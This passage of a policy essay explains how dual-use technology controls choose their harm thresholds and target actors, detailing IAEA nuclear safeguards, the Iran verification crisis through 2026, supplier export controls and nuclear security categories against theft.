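# Which Harms and Which Actors Dual-Use Technology Controls Should Target

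## What control regimes choose when they choose a target

Dual-use technology is any material, equipment, software or knowledge that has both legitimate civilian uses and destructive ones. Plutonium, for example, can fuel a power reactor or a bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that checks the peaceful use of nuclear energy, account for plutonium in kilograms and treat 8 kilograms as roughly the amount at which a nuclear explosive becomes possible. Their inspections target governments. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) gives the purpose of the inspections as verifying states' commitments and deterring states through the risk of early detection.

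Hospitals that irradiate donated blood with caesium-137 keep a dangerous radioactive material, but nobody can make a nuclear explosion with it. The fear is that someone will steal it to build a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. In the United States, a state or federal regulator licenses these irradiators, according to *Replacing Cesium-137 Blood Irradiators* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group. The machines typically contain enough caesium-137 to fall under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material* (2013). These rules target thieves and dishonest employees by requiring the licence holder to guard against theft and to investigate the background of anyone who may approach the source unescorted.

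The split applies across the whole nuclear field. In the nuclear chapter of *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016, American Academy of Arts and Sciences), James Acton finds "two largely separate systems". One tries to keep more states from getting nuclear weapons. The other tries to keep unauthorised people away from nuclear material and facilities, and most countries direct it mainly at non-state actors. Acton leaves radioactive but non-nuclear material, such as the hospital's caesium, outside both because the remedies and the consequences of failure differ.

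### Two choices

A control regime is a set of treaties, laws, supplier agreements or company rules that limits who may have or use a technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares several regimes by purpose, powers, governance structure and record of non-compliance. Defining a regime's purpose involves two decisions. The first sets the harm threshold, which is the amount of material, capability or damage at which the rules begin to apply. The second sets the actor assumption, which is the kind of adversary the regime is meant to stop, including its resources, skill and access.

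The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This definition covers terrorist groups, criminals, and laboratory insiders who act alone.

Even the definition of dual-use can assume a particular kind of actor. The European Commission's definition covers goods with civil and military uses, which suggests armies. The US National Academy of Sciences, writing about biology in 2004, described technologies that can be used for either human betterment or bioterrorism. Analysts at the University of Maryland went further and proposed oversight of research that could cause harm by accident. Elisa Harris, a biological weapons specialist who edited the Academy volume, presents all three in her introduction but does not adopt any one of them for every technology.

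A control that works against one kind of actor can fail against another. Nuclear inspectors aim for "timely warning", which means alerting other governments early enough for them to put pressure on the offender before it finishes a bomb. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* points out that this does not apply directly to terrorists, who are immune to political pressure and may evade capture for a long time once they have escaped with the material. A small diversion may also be of little use to a state with hidden plants of its own, but it would be enough for a group that wants only one or two weapons.

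The two choices make a grid, with harm on one side and the actor on the other.

| | Lone individual | State |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic harm** | A trained biologist releases a lethal, contagious pathogen (hypothetical) | North Korea builds nuclear weapons |
| **Local harm** | A teenage hacker breaks into a company's computers | The Stuxnet computer worm wrecks centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant |

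Most adversaries, such as terrorist groups, criminal gangs and companies, fall somewhere between the columns. The boundaries are also unclear, since a private laboratory may carry out biodefence research that a government pays for. IAEA inspections belong in the top right corner, and the caesium rules belong lower and further left, though a well-organised group could also steal a caesium source.

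High-end controls are those that focus on catastrophic harm and on the states or well-funded groups able to cause it. Lower-level harm is any harm below a regime's threshold, whether it comes from one small event or a great many.

### How a regime draws its line

Once a control regime has a target, it needs a test that an inspector or a customs officer can apply. Quantity is the simplest test if someone can measure the material, but it also requires a rule about what counts as one holding. The US regulations on radioactive sources add together everything a thief could reach by breaching a single physical barrier, so two machines count as one holding if they are in the same locked room, but not if they are behind separate barriers.

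Export controls mostly work by listing the items they cover. The Zangger Committee, a group of countries that belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), publishes a trigger list. When a member exports an item on that list to a country without nuclear weapons, the nuclear material involved must come under IAEA inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, another group of exporting countries, has its own trigger list and a second list for goods with ordinary industrial uses. Pressure transducers, for example, help to monitor centrifuge plants and do the same job in factories that have nothing to do with uranium. With a list, exporters can see clearly whether an item is controlled, but lists go out of date. By 2016 the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on biological and chemical weapons materials, listed more than 125 pathogens and toxins, and synthetic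 biology was adding to the number of potential threat agents.

A test of intended purpose does not go out of date as a list does. A treaty with a general purpose criterion bans any agent that its holder intends for hostile use, whether or not the agent is listed. But intent is hard to prove. For states that have put all their nuclear material under inspection, the IAEA avoids this problem by defining diversion as removing material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore do not have to establish what missing material was for.

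Specialists disagree about how far anyone can assess intent. Jonathan Tucker, who edited a 2012 book on emerging biological and chemical technologies, built a scoring framework that presumed malign intent on the part of some potential users, because he thought the evidence about motives was too thin, especially for non-state actors. Michael Moodie, a former US arms control official, objected in his review *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, published by the Arms Control Association, that one of the book's case studies counted against this presumption. Amiton began as an insecticide and became a weapon only because a network of people in government and industry worked to turn it into one. Moodie asks why a framework should take for granted a step that required so much effort. He has a point about the history, but it is less clear how a licensing officer could use it, since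 the officer has to guess a buyer's intent from an order form.

Controls can also target items by what they are capable of doing. In Resolution 1540, the Security Council defined "means of delivery" as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that are capable of delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed for such use". The second condition excludes many systems that meet the first. A crop-spraying drone might well be capable of spreading a chemical agent, but it falls outside the definition because it was not designed for that.

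The last way to draw the line is by the amount of damage, in deaths or money, as California's 2025 law on advanced AI models does. This addresses the concern directly, but damage can be measured only after the event, so anyone applying the rule beforehand has to forecast it.

### What covers the rest

Each of these tests leaves something out, and sometimes another international instrument covers it. The NPT binds states, but for decades no general rule obliged them to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which the Arms Control Association says "filled a gap in international law" (*UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*). The resolution is a Council decision, not a treaty, but it binds every UN member. Each must outlaw the making, possession and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by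 non-state actors, and must secure related materials, police its borders and control exports.

Domestic licensing is the main control on the hospital's caesium. The IAEA has a code of conduct on radioactive sources, but it is not binding, so a hospital's obligations depend on the country it is in.

Criminal law covers less serious harms than any of these regimes, and it applies to anyone. By 2016, 47 states had joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and so agreed to make unauthorised access to a computer a crime. But prosecution normally follows an attempt, and controls on catastrophic weapons need to work before one is made. Safety regulation may also improve security unintentionally. A laboratory that contains its pathogens to protect staff also makes them somewhat harder to steal. This overlap is specific to biology, since nuclear safety law is entirely separate from the law on nuclear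 security and non-proliferation.

And sometimes nothing covers the remainder. No international inspectorate checks civilian biology for weapons work as the IAEA checks civilian nuclear plants.

### Weighing rare disasters against frequent small ones

Whether a gap matters depends on how much harm comes through it. The usual measure is expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

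In a hypothetical country, one well-funded group makes one attempt at a catastrophic attack over ten years, with a 1 per cent chance of success and 100,000 deaths if it succeeds. Expected harm is 1 × 0.01 × 100,000, or 1,000 deaths. Over the same decade, individuals and small gangs attempt 500 minor attacks. One in five succeeds and each success kills ten people, so expected harm is also 1,000 deaths (500 × 0.2 × 10).

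The small attacks and the catastrophe have the same expected toll of 1,000 deaths per decade, but a government would find the toll of the small attacks much easier to measure. About ten of them succeed each year, so after a few years officials would know the figures well and could tell whether a new rule had helped. The catastrophe fails to happen in 99 out of 100 decades, with or without good controls, so experience can hardly correct the estimate of its probability. If the true chance per decade is 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the expected toll falls to 100 deaths, and if it is 5 per cent, the toll rises to 5,000.

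A regime can act on each factor in the formula. Deterrence lowers the number of attempts. Controls on a chokepoint lower the chance of success. A chokepoint is a scarce input or step that a dangerous project needs and that a regime can watch or deny. Emergency planning reduces the damage. Multiplying these factors does not determine whether 100,000 deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over many years. That question comes up again in the arguments for and against concentrating controls on the worst harms.

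### Why some technologies are easier to control

Some technologies have far more chokepoints than others, which limits the targets a regime's designers can choose. In 2006 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed a spectrum of weapons from most to least open to non-proliferation efforts: nuclear, biological, then cyber. In *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of the American Academy volume, Harris turns this into a continuum of governability with the same order, and attributes each technology's place on it largely to material features. Her comparison describes the technologies as they stood in 2016.

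| | Nuclear | Biological | Information technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Military | Civilian | Civilian |
| **Key inputs** | Plutonium, enriched uranium, enrichment and reprocessing plants | Pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment with wide legitimate use | No special materials or facilities |
| **Who has them** | 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants; fewer than 10 suppliers | Government, university and company laboratories in many countries | Anyone with a computer |
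| **Effort to make a weapon** | Costly; takes a national programme | New pathogens ever easier to make; weaponising and spreading them hard | Many tools easy and cheap; high-end uses hard |
| **Worst effects** | Mass death and destruction | Mass death of people, animals or plants | Economic damage; deaths only indirectly |

Inspectors can do so much by tracking kilograms of nuclear material because a bomb needs one of a few materials, those materials come from a few kinds of plant, and governments own or license nearly all of the plants. Harris finds no such choke points in the cyber case, and for that reason she judges efforts to govern the development of cyber weapons "nearly impossible."

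She also lists 27 kinds of governance measure, from treaty bans to codes of ethics, and marks which exist for each technology. Biology has 25, nuclear technology has 21 and one partial entry, and information technology has 5. The count makes biology look better governed than it is, because a single national example is enough for a "yes". The "yes" for research oversight, for instance, is based on one Danish law. One of the two measures biology lacks is international oversight of civilian activity, on which nuclear non-proliferation relies most.

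Placing each technology at a single point on a line also hides the variation within it. Nuclear technology is the most governable, yet work on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb gives off no obvious signature, so inspectors can barely see it. Conversely, the most destructive cyber weapons are hard to build, although crude ones are cheap. In biology, the difficulty comes late in the process, in producing a weapons-grade agent and dispersing it effectively.

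A technology's danger is a poor guide to how easily it can be governed. Tucker's framework rated the two separately. It based the risk of misuse on how accessible a technology is, how easily someone could misuse it, how much harm could follow and how soon. It based governability on such things as maturity, speed of advance, international spread, and whether the technology consists of hardware or information. Of 14 technologies, only chemical microprocessing devices, which are miniature systems for making chemicals, scored high on both. Moodie notes that an equally expert panel might have scored the technologies differently.

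Politics explains the rest of the pattern. Harris concludes that governments accept limits on their own use of a technology only when the stakes are high enough, and that human lives have counted most. By 2016 cyberattacks had blocked Estonian government and banking services and put the records of tens of millions of customers of the retailer Target at risk, but they had killed nobody, and no treaty against cyber weapons followed.

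## Nuclear safeguards: bomb quantities diverted by states

The NPT, which came into force in 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had nuclear weapons when it was written: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to make or acquire a nuclear weapon. In exchange, all members keep the right to use nuclear energy peacefully, and the five agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

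The promise is hard to check because a civilian nuclear programme can supply most of what a bomb needs. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a chain reaction going, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors use. The same machines can enrich it further, to the 90 per cent or so that weapons designers want. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The treaty bans neither kind of plant, but Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

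Safeguards target governments because governments promised not to divert nuclear material to weapons. A government can also declare a whole country's stock and let inspectors in, and it has something to lose if they catch it cheating. But the governments that negotiated the rules also wanted protection from the inspectors. The 1972 model agreement requires the IAEA to avoid hampering a country's economic development or interfering unduly in its plants. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, reprints the agreement's main clauses in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005).

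### From declaration to the Security Council

A state first sets up a national system for tracking nuclear material, then sends the IAEA an inventory and the design of each site. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location. Modified Code 3.1 requires a government to submit the design of a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule required the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be almost finished. Iran stopped applying the newer rule in February 2021. It is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026).

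The next step is accounting. For each part of a site, and for each period, the operator and the inspectors work out how much material is missing from the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and losses − closing stock

Recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should match in a store full of sealed cans, but they rarely do in a plant that dissolves fuel and pumps it around, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. At reprocessing plants, Cochran puts the usual discrepancy at 0.5 to 1 per cent of what goes through. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of used fuel a year separates about 800 kg of plutonium, so its books could be out by 4 to 8 kg. Some commercial plants are ten times larger. Cochran estimates that a state with one of those could divert a bomb's worth of plutonium in about a month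 without inspectors noticing, unless somebody informed on it.

Because the books have this weakness, inspectors also rely on containment and surveillance. They put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras to record what happens between visits. If the seals are intact and the footage shows nothing unusual, inspectors do not need to measure everything again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and if it is broken, inspectors have to go back and measure.

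During an inspection, IAEA staff compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count and measure items, and check that the building still matches its design. In enrichment plants they also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust. Marvin Miller, a specialist quoted by Cochran, thought this technique had greatly improved the odds of catching a plant that secretly made highly enriched uranium. It did not help with a plant that made more low-enriched uranium than declared, and the surplus could feed a hidden plant elsewhere. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

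The last step is political. If the inspectors cannot verify that a state has kept its material in peaceful use, the Director General reports this to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds the state in non-compliance, the IAEA's statute requires the Board to report it to the UN Security Council, as France, Germany, Britain and the United States reminded the Board in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

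### How much material and how much time

The IAEA plans its safeguards around two numbers. The first, the significant quantity, is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for processing losses and differs from a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. The second, the timeliness goal, is the longest the IAEA wants to go before detecting a diversion. It depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

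| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal | IAEA estimate of time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | As above | 3 months | 1–3 months |
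| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year | 3–12 months |

The conversion times are based on a state that already has every secret workshop it needs, has practised on substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. These conditions are the safeguards regime's most concrete description of the actor it targets, and hardly any terrorist group would meet them.

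Inspectors have to come often enough that a state could not remove a significant quantity and work it into a bomb between visits. A hypothetical store of 40 kg of separated plutonium holds five significant quantities. The state could take one out overnight, so inspectors aim to check the store every month. If the same 40 kg were still inside used fuel, the state would have to reprocess it first, and a check every three months would be enough. To catch a state that takes a little at a time, inspectors also check whether the amounts missing from the accounts over a whole period, often a year, add up to a significant quantity.

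The IAEA has not always met these goals. Cochran wrote in 2005 that inspections were less frequent than intended because the agency was short of money and member countries resisted. The agency may also choose to inspect a country less often once it is satisfied that the country has declared everything.

Iran's stockpile shows how the units work. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. If all of it was at 60 per cent, the sum is short:

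440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, warned that Iran could build as many as ten bombs from the stockpile if it decided to, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

Iran also had 6,024 kg of uranium enriched to at most 5 per cent. That could contain about 301 kg of uranium-235, more than the 60 per cent material does, yet it counts as only four significant quantities because Iran would have to enrich it much further. Another 184 kg was enriched to up to 20 per cent, the level at which the counting rule changes, and could contain about 37 kg of uranium-235. At exactly 20 per cent, this material would make one and a half significant quantities and inspectors should check it every month,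 whereas at 19.9 per cent it would make half of one and the goal would be a check every year.

### Are the quantities too high?

Cochran and his colleague Christopher Paine argued that the safeguards thresholds are about eight times too high and should be near 1 kg for plutonium and 3 kg for highly enriched uranium. The amount a bomb needs depends on the builder's skill and the size of the explosion. They estimated that even a builder with low technical capability could get 20 kilotons, roughly the force of the Nagasaki bomb, from 6 kg of plutonium.

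The US Department of Energy's figure for plutonium is 4 kg, half the IAEA's. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) attributes the gap to the two organisations' different assumptions about the adversary. Moore was responding to a November 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, about uranium enriched to just below 20 per cent.

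Developers of some new reactors want to use this uranium as fuel, and it counts as low-enriched. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium at 20 per cent contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity under the measure for low-enriched uranium. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which is three significant quantities under the measure for highly enriched uranium. Much of the enrichment work is already done at 20 per cent. Even starting from ordinary reactor fuel at 4 per cent, a state can save more than 80 per cent of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade if it is willing to waste some of the uranium.

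The main objection to lowering the threshold is cost. Moore points out that if the IAEA cut the plutonium value from 8 kg to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget he calls chronically short, so any change becomes a political fight among its members. Safeguards work in Iran alone used to take more than 1,000 person-days a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. The IAEA (2025) put the extra cost of applying the Additional Protocol (a broader inspection agreement) and monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal in Iran at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million.

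Moore's doubling probably does not hold everywhere. It fits a plant that accumulates plutonium steadily. At 4 kg a month, such a plant reaches the present threshold in two months and would reach the lower one in one. But a store that already holds 40 kg is on the monthly schedule under either threshold. Much of the added cost would come from small sites now below the threshold, which are the ones that worry the critics. Still, the advisers who recommended numerical goals to the IAEA in 1977 called them provisional guidelines for planning inspections, so the present values should not be read as a finding of physics.

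Cochran's objection about time is harder to answer. If a state can make bomb parts from metal in seven to ten days, a monthly check may find the diversion three weeks too late. Even if an inspector noticed it the same day, ten days would hardly be enough for the IAEA to write its report and for the Board to pass it to the Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work. He concludes that countries without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or have enrichment or reprocessing plants.

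That would add months of warning. It would also reopen the bargain, because non-nuclear members gave up the bomb partly in return for civilian nuclear technology. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had all built enrichment plants by the time Cochran wrote. He also assumes, in his ten-day figure, that a state has finished every other preparation undetected. Foreign intelligence services may well notice something earlier, but inspectors cannot count on that.

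### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

The failure that changed safeguards most occurred in Iraq and had little to do with either number. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that it had also been running a large secret weapons programme. Inspectors had been checking that declared material was where Iraq said it was, and a smaller significant quantity would not have helped them find sites that Iraq had not declared.

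IAEA staff worked for four years on a remedy, and in 1997 the Board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol. The Protocol is voluntary, but a country that adopts it must tell the IAEA much more, for example about its uranium ore and its plans for the nuclear fuel cycle. Inspectors can also ask to visit places where the country has declared no nuclear material.

The Additional Protocol also lets the IAEA reach a stronger conclusion. For a country with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency can conclude at most that the *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. With the Protocol in force, and after a long evaluation, it can conclude this of *all* nuclear material in the country. By the IAEA's count for 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements and 137 of those also had Additional Protocols, but only 75, just over half of the 137, had received the stronger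 conclusion. The number for 2025 was again 75, with evaluations still under way for 63 more, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

Hidden enrichment plants are hard to find even with better access. Miller estimates that a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might need only 500 square metres of floor and less than 100 kilowatts of power. It would release very little into the air, because the machines run under vacuum and a leak mostly draws air in. Cochran adds that a declared enrichment plant makes a secret one easier to hide, because it gives the state an innocent reason to buy the parts.

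Mauricio Baker takes a more favourable view of nuclear verification as a whole in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He reviewed how it had worked under three types of agreement and concluded that governments had managed its difficulties successfully. That is a fair judgement of a system that was reformed after Iraq, but the more recent test in Iran since 2025 has been less encouraging.

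### Iran since the bombing

IAEA inspectors had found traces of uranium at undeclared sites in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed for years to cooperate with the inspectors' investigation. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

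A few inspections resumed that autumn, at the Bushehr power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In November Iran cancelled its agreement with the IAEA on how to restart inspections. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

By late 2026 the inspectors could vouch for very little. Grossi told the Board in November that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, as reported by Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, which is nowhere near weapons grade. On nearly everything else the IAEA had no answer:

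- It could not say how much enriched uranium Iran still had, where it was or what form it was in.
- It could not confirm that Iran had stopped enriching, as the Security Council requires.
- It did not know how many centrifuges Iran had. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that make them in February 2021, more than four years before the bombing.
- It did not know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant was. Iran announced the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

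Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles going regularly to the entrance of the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, but the images did not show what the vehicles were carrying.

By mid-November 2026, IAEA inspectors had been unable for seventeen months to check material that they should see every month. The IAEA had told Iran as early as July 2025 that verification was overdue. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a Board resolution of 10 June, notes that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material it had been unable to verify. Iran also does not have the Additional Protocol in force, though it applied the Protocol from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. The IAEA says that until Iran applies it again, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared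 material.

Although the warning was prompt, the Board waited fifteen months after its non-compliance finding before it reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. The four Western governments that proposed the resolution say the Board was giving Iran time to cooperate. The report was the Board's first on Iran to the Council in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Twenty-three countries voted for the resolution, and Russia, China and Niger voted against it. Because Russia and China can veto any Council decision, action there is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council imposed sanctions after the previous report, in 2006.

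Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow, and argues that it cannot discuss inspections while the US president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. The IAEA maintains that no country may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities are also unlawful. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been running, and since it began, no inspector has been able to check the uranium those plants had already produced. Lower significant quantities would not have changed any of this. If the threshold were halved, the missing stockpile would count as 21 bombs' worth, but inspectors would still be unable to check it.

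### What the suppliers add

Inspectors check existing plants, but exporting countries can stop some plants from being built. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members agree to export the items on their trigger list only under IAEA safeguards. Since 1992 they have also required most buyers outside the five nuclear-weapon states to have safeguards on all their nuclear material, so a country cannot put one imported reactor under inspection while running a weapons programme at uninspected sites. Members also promise special restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology.

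The Group's second list, of industrial goods with nuclear uses, also dates from 1992, after Iraq's programme had shown how much a state could buy on the ordinary market. This list partly addresses Cochran's worry about cover, because a licensing officer in the exporting country might see an order for extra centrifuge parts that an inspector at a declared plant may never see.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not a treaty, and members enforce them through their own export laws. Members can also agree to exceptions, as they did in 2008 when they allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. The Group cannot control what outsiders sell. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan ran a network that supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and evaded export controls by using middlemen and workshops in several countries.

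### What safeguards leave out

The largest omission from safeguards is existing nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer, and their safeguards agreements do not cover their arsenals. They promise in the NPT not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else, but their only promise about their own weapons is to negotiate on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

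Some military uses are also exempt in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors, so these countries may take uranium out of normal safeguards to fuel a submarine. The IAEA is still working out arrangements with the countries that plan to do this.

Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual checks. The IAEA tightened the protocol's standard text about 20 years ago, but in 2024 fifteen states still used the old version, and the agency could not draw any conclusion about them.

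Radioactive sources such as the hospital's caesium-137 have no significant quantity and fall under licensing instead.

Safeguards do not physically protect material from thieves, either. Good accounts may show afterwards that plutonium is missing, and they make it harder for an employee to take some unnoticed. But if an armed gang stole 7 kg from a store, it would have enough for a bomb by Cochran and Paine's figures, even though that is less than one significant quantity. The national government and the plant's guards are responsible for stopping such a theft, under separate rules on physical protection and Resolution 1540.

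## Nuclear security: theft and sabotage by armed groups and insiders

Early in the nuclear age, American officials treated the theft of nuclear material as a problem for each country's own authorities. They assumed that a plant's managers would follow national policy, and that anyone who took material against orders would be "only one or a few people", in the words of a US document quoted in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017). A government could deal with a few thieves itself, but it couldn't be relied on to report its own diversion of material, so detecting diversion became the job of international inspectors.

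The need for secrecy is another reason to keep nuclear security under national control. Safeguards reassure other countries because outsiders can check a state's records of its nuclear material, but a guard roster becomes less useful as more people see it. Few governments would let foreigners judge how their police and soldiers protect a site.

Both systems rely on nuclear accounting, but its errors at large plants could hide a theft as easily as a diversion. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, consider a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of used fuel a year and measures its input to within 1 per cent. The smallest loss its accounts would reveal with 95 per cent confidence is 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. An employee stealing for a terrorist group would need only a small fraction of that.

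Plants therefore vet their staff and forbid anyone to work alone in the most sensitive areas. Masahiro Kikuchi, a Japanese specialist in nuclear accounting, thinks this is not enough, because terrorists could coerce even a loyal employee by threatening his family. He wants plants to inventory their nuclear material far more often, and each national regulator to decide how small a theft the accounts must reveal, and how soon, based on the threats its country faces.

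### Treaties without inspectors

The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980. Its protection rules originally applied only to civilian nuclear material in international transport. It also required members to make the theft of nuclear material a crime, and to prosecute or extradite suspects. A 2005 amendment extended the protection rules to material in domestic use or storage, and required members to protect nuclear plants against sabotage. The amendment took effect only in 2016, because two-thirds of the members had to ratify it first. More than 160 states have joined the convention and more than 130 have accepted the amendment.

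The amended convention contains twelve principles, which members must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", but no inspector checks whether they do. The IAEA will send advisers to review a country's security if the government invites them, and the government decides how much of their report to publish. The convention also does not cover military material, which makes up more than four-fifths of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium.

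The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, adopted by the UN General Assembly in 2005, requires members to make it a crime to possess radioactive material or a nuclear device with intent to kill, injure or do serious damage, and to attack a nuclear plant with the same intent. It covers dirty bombs as well as nuclear explosives. It exempts the activities of states' armed forces.

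### How much material needs the strongest guard

The physical protection convention sorts nuclear material into three categories, and so do the IAEA's security recommendations. Category I material needs the strongest protection. The quantities are much smaller than the ones inspectors use to plan safeguards:

| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III | Significant quantity |
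|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg | 25 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg | 75 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent | None | None | 10 kg or more | 75 kg |

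Category I, the strongest level of protection, thus begins at a quarter of a significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for highly enriched uranium. These low thresholds make sense for theft, since a group could combine material stolen from several places. They also partly address Cochran's complaint about the safeguards thresholds, because a store with 7 kg of plutonium is well inside Category I.

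The weak point in the categories is uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, which never reaches Category I, however much of it a site holds. A tonne at 19.75 per cent contains almost 200 kg of uranium-235 but stays in Category II.

The Category II rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, date from 1979. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered extra security at fuel plants with Category I and Category III material, but it wrote no equivalent measures for Category II because no fuel plant then held Category II quantities. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would fill this gap by requiring sites with Category II quantities to detect a theft promptly and to delay anyone who tries to carry off material in bulk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism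 Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls this change a "bright spot" in a proposal it otherwise condemns.

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

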